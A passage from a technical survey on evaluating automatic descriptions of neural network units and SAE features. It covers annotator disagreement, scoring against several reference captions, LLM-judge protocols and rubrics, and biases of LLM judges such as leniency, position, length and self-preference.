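3. Raters saw the phrase with the patches and said whether it was valid. Units whose phrase passed counted as interpretable.
4. For the interpretable units, raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, in random order, and raters did not know which were which.

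| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

People agreed most about layer 5, where many units respond to objects. In layer 1, raters accepted 92% of the human-written phrases for colour units but only 68% for texture units. In layer 5, they accepted 96% for texture units. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people find high-level concepts easy to identify and textures in the lower layers harder.

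The percentages cover only the units that passed step 3 (882 of 1,376, or 64%). Raters had therefore already approved every human phrase in the table once, yet they rejected between 9% and 24% of them when asked again. This rejection rate is a useful estimate of the noise in a single yes/no judgement. If every excluded unit counted as a failure, acceptance would fall to about 69% in layer 5 and 37% in layer 2.

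MILANNOTATIONS covers the same layers of another AlexNet trained on places, where captions had an average similarity of only 0.27. Part of the contrast arises because MILANNOTATIONS did not drop difficult units, as step 3 did. The tasks also differ, since accepting someone else's phrase is much easier than producing the same one independently. Raters may also accept two phrases with different meanings for the same unit. For one unit, people had written "windows" and Network Dissection returned a chequered texture. If most of the patches showed windows divided into panes, a rater could reasonably accept both.

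High acceptance and low similarity are therefore compatible. Together they mean that the annotators' descriptions differ without contradicting each other, at least on the images they saw. A study could test this directly by showing each annotator the other two captions for a unit and asking whether they fit.

### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Braylan and colleagues list many sources of disagreement, including differences in annotators' skill and effort, fatigue, difficult items, confusing instructions and the choice of distance function. Five causes matter most for captions of units.

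| Cause | Typical sign | Check | Informative about the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | One person's captions are far from everyone else's on many units | Units with a known concept, or the same unit shown twice | No |
| Wording | The captions lead to the same predictions | Ask each annotator whether the other captions mean the same | No |
| Granularity | One caption covers everything the other does, and more | Inputs that fit only the broader caption | Yes, after the check |
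| Several concepts | Each caption fits some exemplars and not others | Mark which exemplars each caption fits | Yes |
| Competing explanations | Different captions fit the same exemplars | New inputs that fit only one caption | Yes, after the check |

A careless annotator's labels differ from other people's across units. If one worker's captions have an average distance of 0.9 from other people's and everyone else's average is 0.7, the worker is probably the problem, though a person who looks harder than the rest would also stand out. Braylan and colleagues note that skilled annotators make far fewer mistakes than unskilled ones on some items, while both do equally badly on ambiguous items. If experts with plenty of time agree about a unit and hurried crowd workers do not, the workers needed more time or knowledge. If the experts disagree as well, the cause is probably the unit or its exemplars.

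Differences in wording are the least important cause of disagreement, but probably one of the largest contributors to low scores. One way to estimate their share is to compute alpha several times with increasingly lenient distances. Braylan and colleagues did something similar with annotations of names in news articles. Alpha was 0.33 when both the marked words and the type of name had to match exactly, and 0.41 when partial overlaps counted and the type did not matter. Leniency also makes chance agreement more likely, but alpha corrects for that, so the rise suggests that some of the disagreement was over details. For captions, the first distance could require identical text, the second could accept texts judged to mean the same, and the third could also accept broader or narrower descriptions.

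Marking which exemplars each caption fits helps with the remaining causes of disagreement. Suppose eight of 15 images show plaid shirts and the other seven show trees. The captions "plaid shirts" and "trees" would fit different images, which suggests that the unit encodes two concepts. If two captions both fit every image, as "windows" and "chequered texture" might, the exemplars provide no basis for choosing between them.

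When two descriptions both fit the examples that annotators saw, the unit's response to new inputs can help decide between them. For "brown snakes" and "long, thin objects", the unit could be tested on a picture of a white pole and a close-up of a brown snake's head. A unit that responds to the pole but not the head responds to the shape. Sometimes both descriptions remain plausible because each captures part of the pattern, and some units may have no single correct description.

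Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Braylan and colleagues warn that annotators can share a bias, and annotators who see the same 15 images will also miss whatever those images leave out. Three careful people who see only buses will all write "buses", even if the unit also responds to lorries. A more varied set of images could lower agreement but produce better references.

### Disagreement as data

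Researchers who study language annotation call lasting differences between competent annotators *human label variation*. Barbara Plank put "problem" in quotation marks in the title of a 2022 paper on the subject. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski (2019) described disagreements about what follows from a sentence as "inherent". James likewise argues that disagreement is not merely noise and that merging answers into one can erase legitimate variation.

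In much of this material, such as labels for the emotion in a sentence, there may be no further fact to consult when people disagree. But a unit's activations are fixed and anyone can measure them, so an experiment can often show that one unit caption predicts them better than another. It would be a mistake to keep captions forever when an experiment can rule them out. The case for keeping several is strongest before anyone has run the experiment, and when the captions do equally well in it.

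Three captions are also a small sample for estimating how much annotators vary. If half of all annotators would describe a unit one way and half another way, three randomly chosen annotators will all give the same description a quarter of the time, making the unit look undisputed. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a related problem for emotion labels, where variation in human answers limits how well any model can predict them, and estimates of that limit based on the variation must be corrected for bias.

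### Scoring with several references

The simplest policy is to reduce the captions to one, as Zhou and colleagues did when they kept the most common or most confident phrase. This loses any concept that only one person noticed. A scorer that keeps all $m$ references $r_1, \dots, r_m$ can average the scores or take the best:

$$s_{avg} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k s(\ell, r_k), \qquad s_{best} = \max_k\, s(\ell, r_k)$$

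A third option is to pool the concepts from all the captions into one reference. This requires a way to compare sets of concepts. Braylan and colleagues describe one for annotations that contain several objects. For each concept in set $A$, find the distance to the nearest concept in set $B$, and average these distances to get $\Delta(A,B)$. The distance between the sets is then

$$D(A,B) = \frac{\Delta(A,B) + \Delta(B,A)}{2}$$

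Suppose two annotators describe the polysemantic neuron from MILAN's tests as "dog faces" and a third writes "cupcakes". Suppose also that the distance between two descriptions is 0 if they name the same concept and 1 if they name different ones, and that the score is 1 minus the distance between the sets of descriptions.

| Label | Average | Best | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog faces" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
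| "cupcakes" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "dog faces or cupcakes" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Taking the best score across annotators ranks the complete label below both partial ones, because no single annotator wrote the complete answer. Averaging the scores narrowly gets the order right here, but it gives "cupcakes" half the score of "dog faces" only because fewer people noticed the cupcakes. Pooling the annotators' descriptions gives the complete label the maximum score.

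Pooling the captions is wrong when they are competing explanations. If one annotator wrote "crosswalk" and another wrote "horizontal lines", a correct label of "horizontal lines" would score lower for leaving out the crosswalk. Taking the label's best score against any single caption is more reasonable in this case, as long as nobody has tested which explanation is right. It also suits captions that differ only in wording. The rule should therefore depend on why the annotators disagree, and a study that applies one rule to every unit will score some of them wrongly.

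Once captions are lists of concepts, agreement between annotators is easier to measure as well. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, extend kappa to raters who may assign several categories to one item. They treat each category $c$ as a separate yes/no decision, work out the observed and expected agreement for it, and combine the results:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_c (P_{o,c} - P_{e,c})}{\sum_c (1 - P_{e,c})}$$

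For the neuron above, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees about dog faces and one agrees about cupcakes. Looking at each concept separately shows that two annotators missed the cupcakes, which a single similarity score between captions would hide. Moons and Vandervieren also allow weights, so that missing an important concept can count more than missing a minor one. Someone still has to decide whether "dog faces" and "the heads of dogs" belong to the same category.

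Researchers can also avoid choosing a reference. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes a test that adds a language model to the pool of annotators and computes alpha for the mixed group, to see whether the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. For units, researchers would replace one of the three captions with the labeller's output and check whether alpha falls.

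Like the baseline from shuffled labels, alpha corrects for generic labels such as "depictions", which plain similarity rewards. Suppose that two human captions are on average 0.75 apart for the same unit and 0.90 apart for different units, and that a labeller gives every unit the label "depictions", which is 0.70 from any human caption. "Depictions" then scores better on plain similarity than a human annotator does. In the mixed pool of two people and the labeller, $D_o$ is $(0.75 + 2 \times 0.70)/3 = 0.72$. For different units, four of the nine possible pairings are between two people, four are between a person and the labeller, and one is between two copies of "depictions", so $D_e$ is $(4 \times 0.90 + 4 \times 0.70 + 0)/9 = 0.71$. Alpha drops from 0.17 for three people to about zero for the mixed pool.

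A labeller that predicts the typical caption for each unit would still do well on this test, and might even raise alpha above the level for three people. Passing shows that the labeller's output is consistent with what people write about the same exemplars. If those exemplars misled all the annotators, a labeller that passes will share their mistake.

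## How language models are used as judges

Comparing labels with references by hand is slow. The SAE that Meng and colleagues used for most of their analysis has about 262,000 features, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 18 weeks of full-time work. An LLM judge can compare them much faster. It also gives researchers more control than embedding similarity, because the judge's instructions can specify whether a broader label, a narrower one or a near miss should pass. With embedding similarity, the encoder's training determines which texts count as similar.

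### Four protocols

| Protocol | What the judge receives | What it returns | Average from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decision | The label, the reference and a rule for what counts as a match | Yes or no | 50% |
| Graded rating | The label, the reference and a scale | A number, such as 1 to 5 | The middle of the scale |
| Choice of reference | The label and a list of $K$ references | One reference | $1/K$ |
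| Choice of input | The label and $m$ inputs, one of which fits the unit | One input | $1/m$ |

For a yes/no decision, the researcher pairs each label with its unit's reference, the judge applies the rule to each pair, and the score is the percentage of yes answers. Shuffling the labels among units, as for embedding cosine, gives a better chance baseline than 50%, because a judge that reads the texts will mostly answer no to unrelated pairs.

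A graded rating starts from the same pair of texts. The judge picks a point on the scale, and a program converts it to a number between 0 and 1 and averages over all units. On a scale from 1 to 5, the conversion is

$$s = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4}$$

Random ratings would average 0.5, and a judge that rated every label 2 would average 0.25, even if 2 meant "mostly unrelated". Each point on the scale needs a description, and preferably an example, because otherwise the boundaries between ratings are unclear.

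To let the judge choose a reference, the researcher lists the references for all the units in the test. The judge picks the one that the label fits best, and the label passes if that is its own unit's reference. Haklay and colleagues tested descriptions of circuit components this way, with two to seven published roles per list. If one role is common, a labeller can beat the chance rate of $1/K$ for $K$ references without knowing anything about individual units. In the greater-than circuit, eight of the 12 components identify the start year, so describing every component that way would score 67%, compared with a chance rate of 50%. The difficulty also depends on how much the references resemble each other. For one of the circuits, the descriptions of two roles begin with the same two sentences and differ only in whether the heads suppress the right name or the wrong one, so a vague label would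 fit both.

In FIND's unit test, the judge chooses among three inputs for each item. The judge never sees the reference, but the researcher has to know which input is right. With only a few items per unit, a judge can score above chance by luck. Schwettmann and colleagues mark a score above 0.33, the chance level, as a success in their examples. A judge that guessed on all ten items would get at least four right, and so pass, for about 44% of functions.

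In both kinds of choice, a label only has to fit the right answer better than it fits the alternatives. Yes/no decisions and ratings don't involve this comparison, so the result depends on how the prompt defines a match.

### SAEVerbalizer's yes/no rule

Meng and colleagues' Reference Agreement score is the percentage of SAEVerbalizer's labels that the judge, the open model Qwen3-30B, accepts as a match for the description on Neuronpedia. The judge reads the Neuronpedia description as "Concept A" and the label as "Concept B", and has to say whether B is "a semantic hit" for A. It can write at most three tokens, so it can't reason before answering.

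The judge is lenient and counts synonyms, strong overlaps, broader or narrower labels and direct associations as matches. For example, one of SAEVerbalizer's labels was "guess what", where Neuronpedia had "guessing or asking questions". SAEVerbalizer's label is narrower, so it should pass. If the two texts were swapped, the label would be broader and would also pass.

Meng and colleagues built three test sets for each SAE: two global sets of 1,000 features each, drawn from the whole SAE, and a low-index set of 200 features with low index numbers. The table shows Reference Agreement for some of the models they trained to write labels.

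| Model | SAE layer | Training pairs | Global, standard filter | Low-index, strict filter | Global, strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | None | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 24,000 | 26.7% | 51.5% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 24,000 | 37.6% | 56.0% | 39.4% |
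| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 24,000 | 17.6% | 35.5% | 14.7% |

The 27B model with 48,000 training pairs did best. The untrained model scored 1.2% to 2.5%, which shows that the judge does not accept every label, even under its generous rule. These scores are a less certain baseline for the trained models, because those models have learned to write in Neuronpedia's style. Scoring shuffled labels from a trained model would test whether style alone produces some yes answers.

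Sampling error is about ±3 percentage points for the best scores on the global sets and between ±5 and ±6 points for the low-index set. Meng and colleagues trained each model once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

One variant added an instruction to "answer with a specific label". Reference Agreement hardly changed, at 52.2%, 78.0% and 54.9%. The instruction may still have affected the labels. The rule accepts both broader and narrower labels, so a labeller could become much more precise without scoring higher.

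### How filtering the references shapes the scores

Qwen3-30B also judged Neuronpedia's descriptions for the filter that every reference in these test sets had passed. The standard filter required at least 4 out of 5 for both consistency and specificity, and the strict filter required a 5 for both. In the hand-checked sample from another layer, only 11.5% of features had a clear pattern and an accurate description. If layer 16 is similar, the best model's scores of 52.3% and 56.1% apply to roughly one feature in nine. Most of the other features may have no good description to agree with.

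Removing features without a pattern probably raises the scores, but the filter also removes vague references, and that should lower the scores. A reference such as "important words" covers many narrower labels, so almost any label would match it under the yes/no rule.

When the model filters reference descriptions, it is instructed to give ones like "words with subsequent context" no more than 2 for specificity, which excludes them. The same model is instructed to accept a superset when it judges labels, so a label too vague to serve as a reference could still count as a match for one.

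Making the filter stricter had no consistent effect. The strictly filtered global set scored higher than the standard one in only nine of the 24 combinations of model, layer and amount of training data that Meng and colleagues report.

The choice of features mattered more. The low-index set scored higher than the strict global set in all 24 combinations. Training these SAEs prioritizes low-index features, so they may represent more common concepts that are easier to name. But when Meng and colleagues ran the best model on a smaller SAE from the same layer, it scored lower on the low-index set (56.5%) than on the global sets (64.4% and 65.9%). The 80.5% is therefore a result for 200 features of one SAE and a poor summary of how well the method works in general.

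### A five-point rubric

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a graded judge to evaluate a similar kind of labeller. They fine-tuned several models to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each labeller receives a feature's direction in place of a word's vector and completes a sentence about what the feature encodes. They tested the labellers on 1,550 features not seen in training, again using Neuronpedia's descriptions as references.

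GPT-4.1-mini compared each label with its reference. Its prompt gives one example for each rating.

| Rating | Score | Meaning | Label in the example | Reference in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Completely unrelated | Cooking recipes | Financial transactions |
| 2 | 0.25 | Mostly unrelated | Dogs and cats | Farm animals |
| 3 | 0.50 | Somewhat related | Sunny weather and rain | Climate conditions |
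| 4 | 0.75 | Related and fairly similar | Jazz musicians and concerts | Music |
| 5 | 1 | Same or highly similar | Shakespeare's plays | Works by Shakespeare |

The judge is also instructed to choose 5 when unsure between 4 and 5, which adds 0.25 to the score of each borderline label.

In the prompt's examples, the labels "Jazz musicians and concerts" and "Shakespeare's plays" are both narrower than their references, but the first gets a 4 and the second a 5. The prompt does not explain the difference, though the reason may be that plays make up much of Shakespeare's work while jazz is a small part of music. No example has a label that is broader than its reference, so the judge has to decide without one how to score "music" when the reference is "jazz".

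The prompt begins with the question of whether the description accurately describes when the feature activates. The judge receives only the label and the reference, so it can't determine this and can only rate how close the two are.

### The rubric compared with a behaviour-based score

Li and colleagues also scored the labels with a simulator, a language model that predicts from a feature's label how strongly the feature will activate on each token of a text. The simulator score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. The table shows both scores multiplied by 100.

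| Source of the labels | LLM judge | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia's descriptions | 100 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new one and copies its description. These copied descriptions score 58.5 with the judge, so the fine-tuned model's 76.2 is best compared with 58.5 rather than 0. Meng and colleagues compare SAEVerbalizer with an untrained model but not with a method that copies descriptions, so it is unclear how much of their 52.3% such a method could have achieved.

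SelfIE, an earlier method, gives the direction to an untrained model as if it were a word and asks for a definition. Li and colleagues tried five strengths for the inserted direction and kept the best result. SelfIE scored 18 points below the nearest-neighbour method with the judge, but almost three points above it with the simulator. A likely reason is that the nearest-neighbour method copies descriptions from the same catalogue as the references, so they share the references' style and vocabulary. This helps more when a judge compares texts than when a simulator predicts activations.

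The two scores also differ for Neuronpedia's own descriptions. The judge gives them 100 because it compares each one with itself, but they score 43.3 on the simulator, slightly below the fine-tuned Llama's 45.1. On this measure, the average Llama label was at least as good as the average reference. The simulator's training also used Neuronpedia's descriptions, but the resulting bias would more likely favour the references than the new labels.

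### The same five labels under both prompts

The unit with the reference "road transport" shows how much the two prompts differ. The answers below come from reading the instructions, not from running the judges.

| Label | SAEVerbalizer's rule | Rating on the rubric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ground vehicles" | Yes: nearly synonymous | 5: between 4 and 5, so the judge should choose 5 | 1 |
| "transport" | Yes: superset | 4: related and fairly similar | 0.75 |
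| "buses" | Yes: subset | 4: like jazz and music | 0.75 |
| "traffic jams" | Yes: direct association | 3: somewhat related | 0.50 |
| "air transport" | Probably no: neither contains the other | 2: like dogs and cats for farm animals | 0.25 |

Four of the five labels pass under the yes/no rule, which gives 80%. The result would be 100% if the judge classified road and air transport as strongly overlapping. The average rubric score is 65%. Only "ground vehicles" gets a 5, the score that counts as a correct match under the rubric, so the share of correct matches is 20%.

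"Transport", "buses" and "traffic jams" therefore all pass the yes/no rule but score below a correct match on the rubric. Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, a judge that treated "transport" and "road transport" as the same, as GPT-4 did in FIND's tests, would give "transport" a 5.

Asking the judge to choose the best-fitting reference from a list can be even more lenient. If the list is "road transport", "winter sports" and "banking", all five labels fit "road transport" best, including "air transport". Adding "air transport" to the list would make that label, a near miss, fail.

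### Why percentages from different papers are not comparable

A prompt in effect gives each kind of label a certain amount of credit. If $w_k$ is the share of labels with relation $k$ to their references (synonym, broader, narrower and so on) and $c_k$ is the credit for that relation, the score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k c_k$$

A labeller's score depends on what share of its labels falls into each category and how much credit the prompt gives that category. Suppose one labeller produces 40% synonyms and 60% unrelated labels, while another produces 70% labels that are too broad and 30% unrelated ones. Unrelated labels get no credit, and a label that is too broad gets a 4 on the rubric.

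| Labeller | Yes/no rule | Average on the rubric | Ratings of 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% synonyms | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% too broad | 70% | 52.5% | 0% |

The second labeller scores higher than the first under the yes/no rule but far lower when only a 5 counts. The choice of prompt can therefore change the labellers' ranking as well as their scores.

An average rating also doesn't show how many labels match. Li and colleagues' 76.2 could mean that about 76% of the labels were perfect and the rest unrelated, or that 95% got a 4 and 5% got a 5. In the second case, all the labels would probably pass SAEVerbalizer's rule. Neither extreme is likely, but the average alone does not rule them out. Comparing 76.2 with 52.3% therefore doesn't show that Li and colleagues have the better labeller.

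The scores for untrained models differ even more. SelfIE scored 40.1 and untrained Gemma scored 1.2% to 2.5%, although both experiments gave a feature's direction to a model with no training in describing it. The experiments used different models and prompts and inserted the direction in different places, and SelfIE had five attempts per feature. But partial credit could explain much of the gap. If 60% of SelfIE's labels were "somewhat related" and 40% "mostly unrelated", it would average 40 with no correct matches.

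Scores produced with the same prompt are not necessarily comparable if the features differ. When Li and colleagues repeated their test with Gemma 2 9B, the model that described its own features scored 43.5, compared with 76.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The nearest-neighbour method's score also fell, from 58.5 to 32.4. Because this method doesn't use a model trained to write descriptions, the drop suggests that these features or their references were harder to match.

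Verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. *From Input to Output* (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements of hypotheses about SAE features, using the same evidence and scoring rules. The two models agreed on whether a hypothesis passed in 87.1% of cases for one score and 80.4% for another. They judged each hypothesis against evidence about the feature rather than against a reference description, so these figures are only a rough guide to how often judges would agree on pairs of labels.

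Researchers comparing two labellers can avoid most of these problems by running both on the same features and giving all the labels to one judge with one prompt. If that is impossible, they can publish the labels and references so that others can rescore the labels. Reporting how many labels received each rating is also more useful than reporting the average, because readers can apply their own cut-off.

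## Bias and error in language-model judges

A judge's bias pushes scores in one direction, and judging more labels does not remove it. Five biases matter most when a judge compares two short descriptions: leniency, order, length, a preference for its own model family, and reliance on its own knowledge over the reference. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as grading answers or ranking summaries, so the effects may be larger or smaller for labels of units.

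### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts labels that it should reject under its instructions. A generous rule like SAEVerbalizer's is different, because the researchers chose it. A likely cause of leniency is that the judge matches the two texts by topic without checking the details. *CLEV* (2025), a study of judges for short answers to questions, found that errors often came from overlooking critical distinctions or how specific the reference answer was.

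In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for SAE features that control personality traits in a language model's writing. They strengthened and weakened each of 723 candidate features, and the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged whether the resulting answers were coherent and changed in the expected direction. Three psychologists judged the same candidates independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The task was to decide whether features were valid, not whether labels matched references.

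| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model found 103 of the 138 features that the psychologists kept, a recall of 75%. Its precision was only 36%, because the psychologists had rejected 183 of the 286 features it kept. The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 candidates, or 70%, but a judge that rejected every candidate would have agreed with the psychologists on 81%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.31. Average agreement among the psychologists before their discussion was 0.74 on a version of kappa for several raters. In the final procedure, a psychologist audits the model's verdicts.

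Other judges are stricter than human raters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that the raters rejected. It sometimes rejected answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. Such a judge would probably mark down labels that are broader than the reference.

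Leniency distorts absolute scores more than rankings if it affects every labeller equally. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language-model judges with 216 people who rated explanations of film recommendations. The judges' rankings of the explanations agreed moderately with the people's, but their ratings agreed poorly.

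However, leniency probably favours labellers that write vague labels. *From Input to Output* describes this problem in an early version of one of its scores. An LLM judge marked which of the words promoted by an SAE feature fitted a description, and the score was the share that fitted, so a very broad description could get full marks by fitting them all. The researchers then added words that the feature made less likely and subtracted credit when the description fitted those too.

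Researchers can reduce leniency by giving the judge examples of labels it should reject, including ones close in meaning to the reference. They still need to compare its verdicts with people's, because the legal example shows that it is hard to guess whether a judge will be too lenient or too strict.

### Order

Judges sometimes favour an option because of its position in the prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this effect is strongest when the options are close in quality. Two labels for the same unit will often be that close.

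*Reliability without Validity* (2026) had judges compare pairs of chat answers in both orders. Without an order effect, the first answer would win half the time. The deviation from one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Large and reasoning models generally deviated less, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a deviation of 0.125.

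*BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which the judge's verdict depended on which summary came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini also mostly preferred the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a weaker preference.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same option wins both times. Randomising the order needs half as many judgements and stops the bias from favouring one labeller, but individual verdicts remain noisy.

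Order can also matter when a judge rates one label at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its scores affects the rating. Choosing a score from a list is like answering a multiple-choice question, so the judge may prefer certain positions. Averaging the ratings over several orderings reduces the effect.

For yes/no decisions, researchers can measure the order effect by swapping the positions of the label and the reference and calculating the share of verdicts that change. The verdict should stay the same under a rule that treats broader and narrower labels alike. If the rule accepts only narrower labels, the prompt has to state which text is the reference, and the swap should change only the order of the two texts.

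### Length

Judges may also prefer longer answers, perhaps because extra detail looks like thoroughness. *Reliability without Validity* measures this by correlating the verdict with the difference in length between the two answers. A positive correlation doesn't prove bias, because the longer answer may be better. The test also used chat answers, which are much longer than most labels.

With short labels, a more likely mechanism is that each added phrase gives the judge another chance to find a match. If the reference is "violins" and the label is "violins, tax forms and snow", a judge that looks for overlap might accept the label even though two thirds of it is wrong.

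Researchers can test a judge with two altered copies of each correct label. One adds a redundant phrase, as in "violins, a kind of instrument", and the other adds a false one, as in "violins and tax forms". The redundant phrase should not change the verdict, and the false one should lower the rating or turn a yes into a no. If the judge fails, researchers can instruct it to check each part of a label separately, or limit all labellers to the same number of words.

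### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge may favour text written by itself or by a related model. One proposed explanation is that judges favour familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own phrasing is usually predictable to it, and related models may use similar phrasing.

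A judge may give its own model family higher scores because it is biased or because that family writes better answers. To separate the two, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgements of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for answer quality, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models from their own families.

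In a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

This preference can exaggerate the difference between two systems. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge and three people rated the same sample of work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models.

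| Model family | Judge's mean rating | People's mean rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.16 |

The judge gave both families higher scores than human raters did, and the difference was larger for GPT. As a result, GPT led by 0.29 in the judge's scores but by only 0.12 in the human ratings.

An LLM often wrote the reference description of a unit, so scoring a label may involve a third model besides the labeler and the judge. If the label and the reference come from related models, they may share a style that makes them look more alike than they are. Giving the judge a reference doesn't reliably remove self-preference either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text and found self-preference with and without references, although adding references usually changed its size.

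The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family than both the labeller and the model that wrote the references. Another is to use a panel of judges. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A panel can cancel out preferences that differ between its members, but it can't correct a mistake they share.

### A second judge and a human check

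*From Input to Output* presents an agent that describes the inputs that activate an SAE feature, the feature's effect on the model's output, and the connection between the two. For example, a feature might activate on "cat" and make words like "cute" more likely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged these descriptions, which could have inflated the scores, so the researchers checked the results in two ways.

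In the first check, GPT-5.6-Sol repeated the judgements for 250 features without seeing the original scores. The two models usually agreed on which descriptions passed, but their ratings of the connection, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed by 0.53 points on average and had a rank correlation of 0.65. These figures don't show which model gave higher ratings, so DeepSeek may still have favoured its own descriptions to some extent. In a better test, both models would also judge descriptions written by a third model. If DeepSeek gave higher ratings than GPT-5.6-Sol only to its own descriptions, that would suggest self-preference rather than general leniency.

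In the second check, two of the researchers rated the connection for 40 features. They saw neither the judge's scores nor each other's ratings. A rating of at least 4 counted as a pass.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Same pass/fail decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first researcher | 0.809 | 38 of 40 |
| Judge and second researcher | 0.777 | 37 of 40 |
| First and second researcher | 0.865 | 37 of 40 |

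The judge agreed with each researcher about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it can do this task. But the sample is small, so agreement on 38 of 40 features is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 99%. The researchers also chose the sample to include low, middle and high scores, which tends to raise correlations.

The pass/fail comparison supports only the cut-off of 4. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 5, the share of features that passed all three of the agent's tests fell from 80.0% to 16.4%. Like the psychologists' task, this task did not involve matching a label to a reference.

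### Knowledge that overrides the reference

A judge needs general knowledge to recognise that "fiddle" means "violin", but it makes errors when it follows that knowledge over a reference that contradicts it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with questions that have known answers. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked 13 judges to grade answers against the reference provided. Each judge graded one answer that matched the new reference, which it should have accepted, and one that gave the original, correct answer, which it should have rejected. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

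| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored no better than the 50% that a judge would get by rejecting every answer, and their scores fell most on answers that matched the false reference. The problem almost disappeared when the reference was replaced with an answer that the judge already treated as correct, so the cause was the conflict between the reference and the judge's knowledge, not the replacement alone.

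Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on these questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did help when the false reference was plausible. GPT-5's small loss suggests that choosing a stronger judge works better than rewording the prompt, although Lee and colleagues found that size alone did not help.

Labels leave less room for this conflict because the judge usually has no prior information about what the unit does. An exception is a well-known unit whose published description the judge has memorised, so researchers can leave the unit's name and location out of the prompt. Ambiguous references can also cause errors. Unless the reference specifies that "Cardigan" is the dog breed, a judge may interpret it as the garment and reject the label "corgis".

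Judges can also err by following the reference faithfully. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges given only a reference score correct answers low when the reference omits them. Averaging several judges' scores does not help, because they all use the same incomplete reference. Researchers can find such gaps by looking for answers that many models share. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, many models gave the same answer to some questions, and it turned out to be a valid synonym missing from the list of accepted answers. When several labellers agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference is worth checking.

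### Correcting an observed match rate

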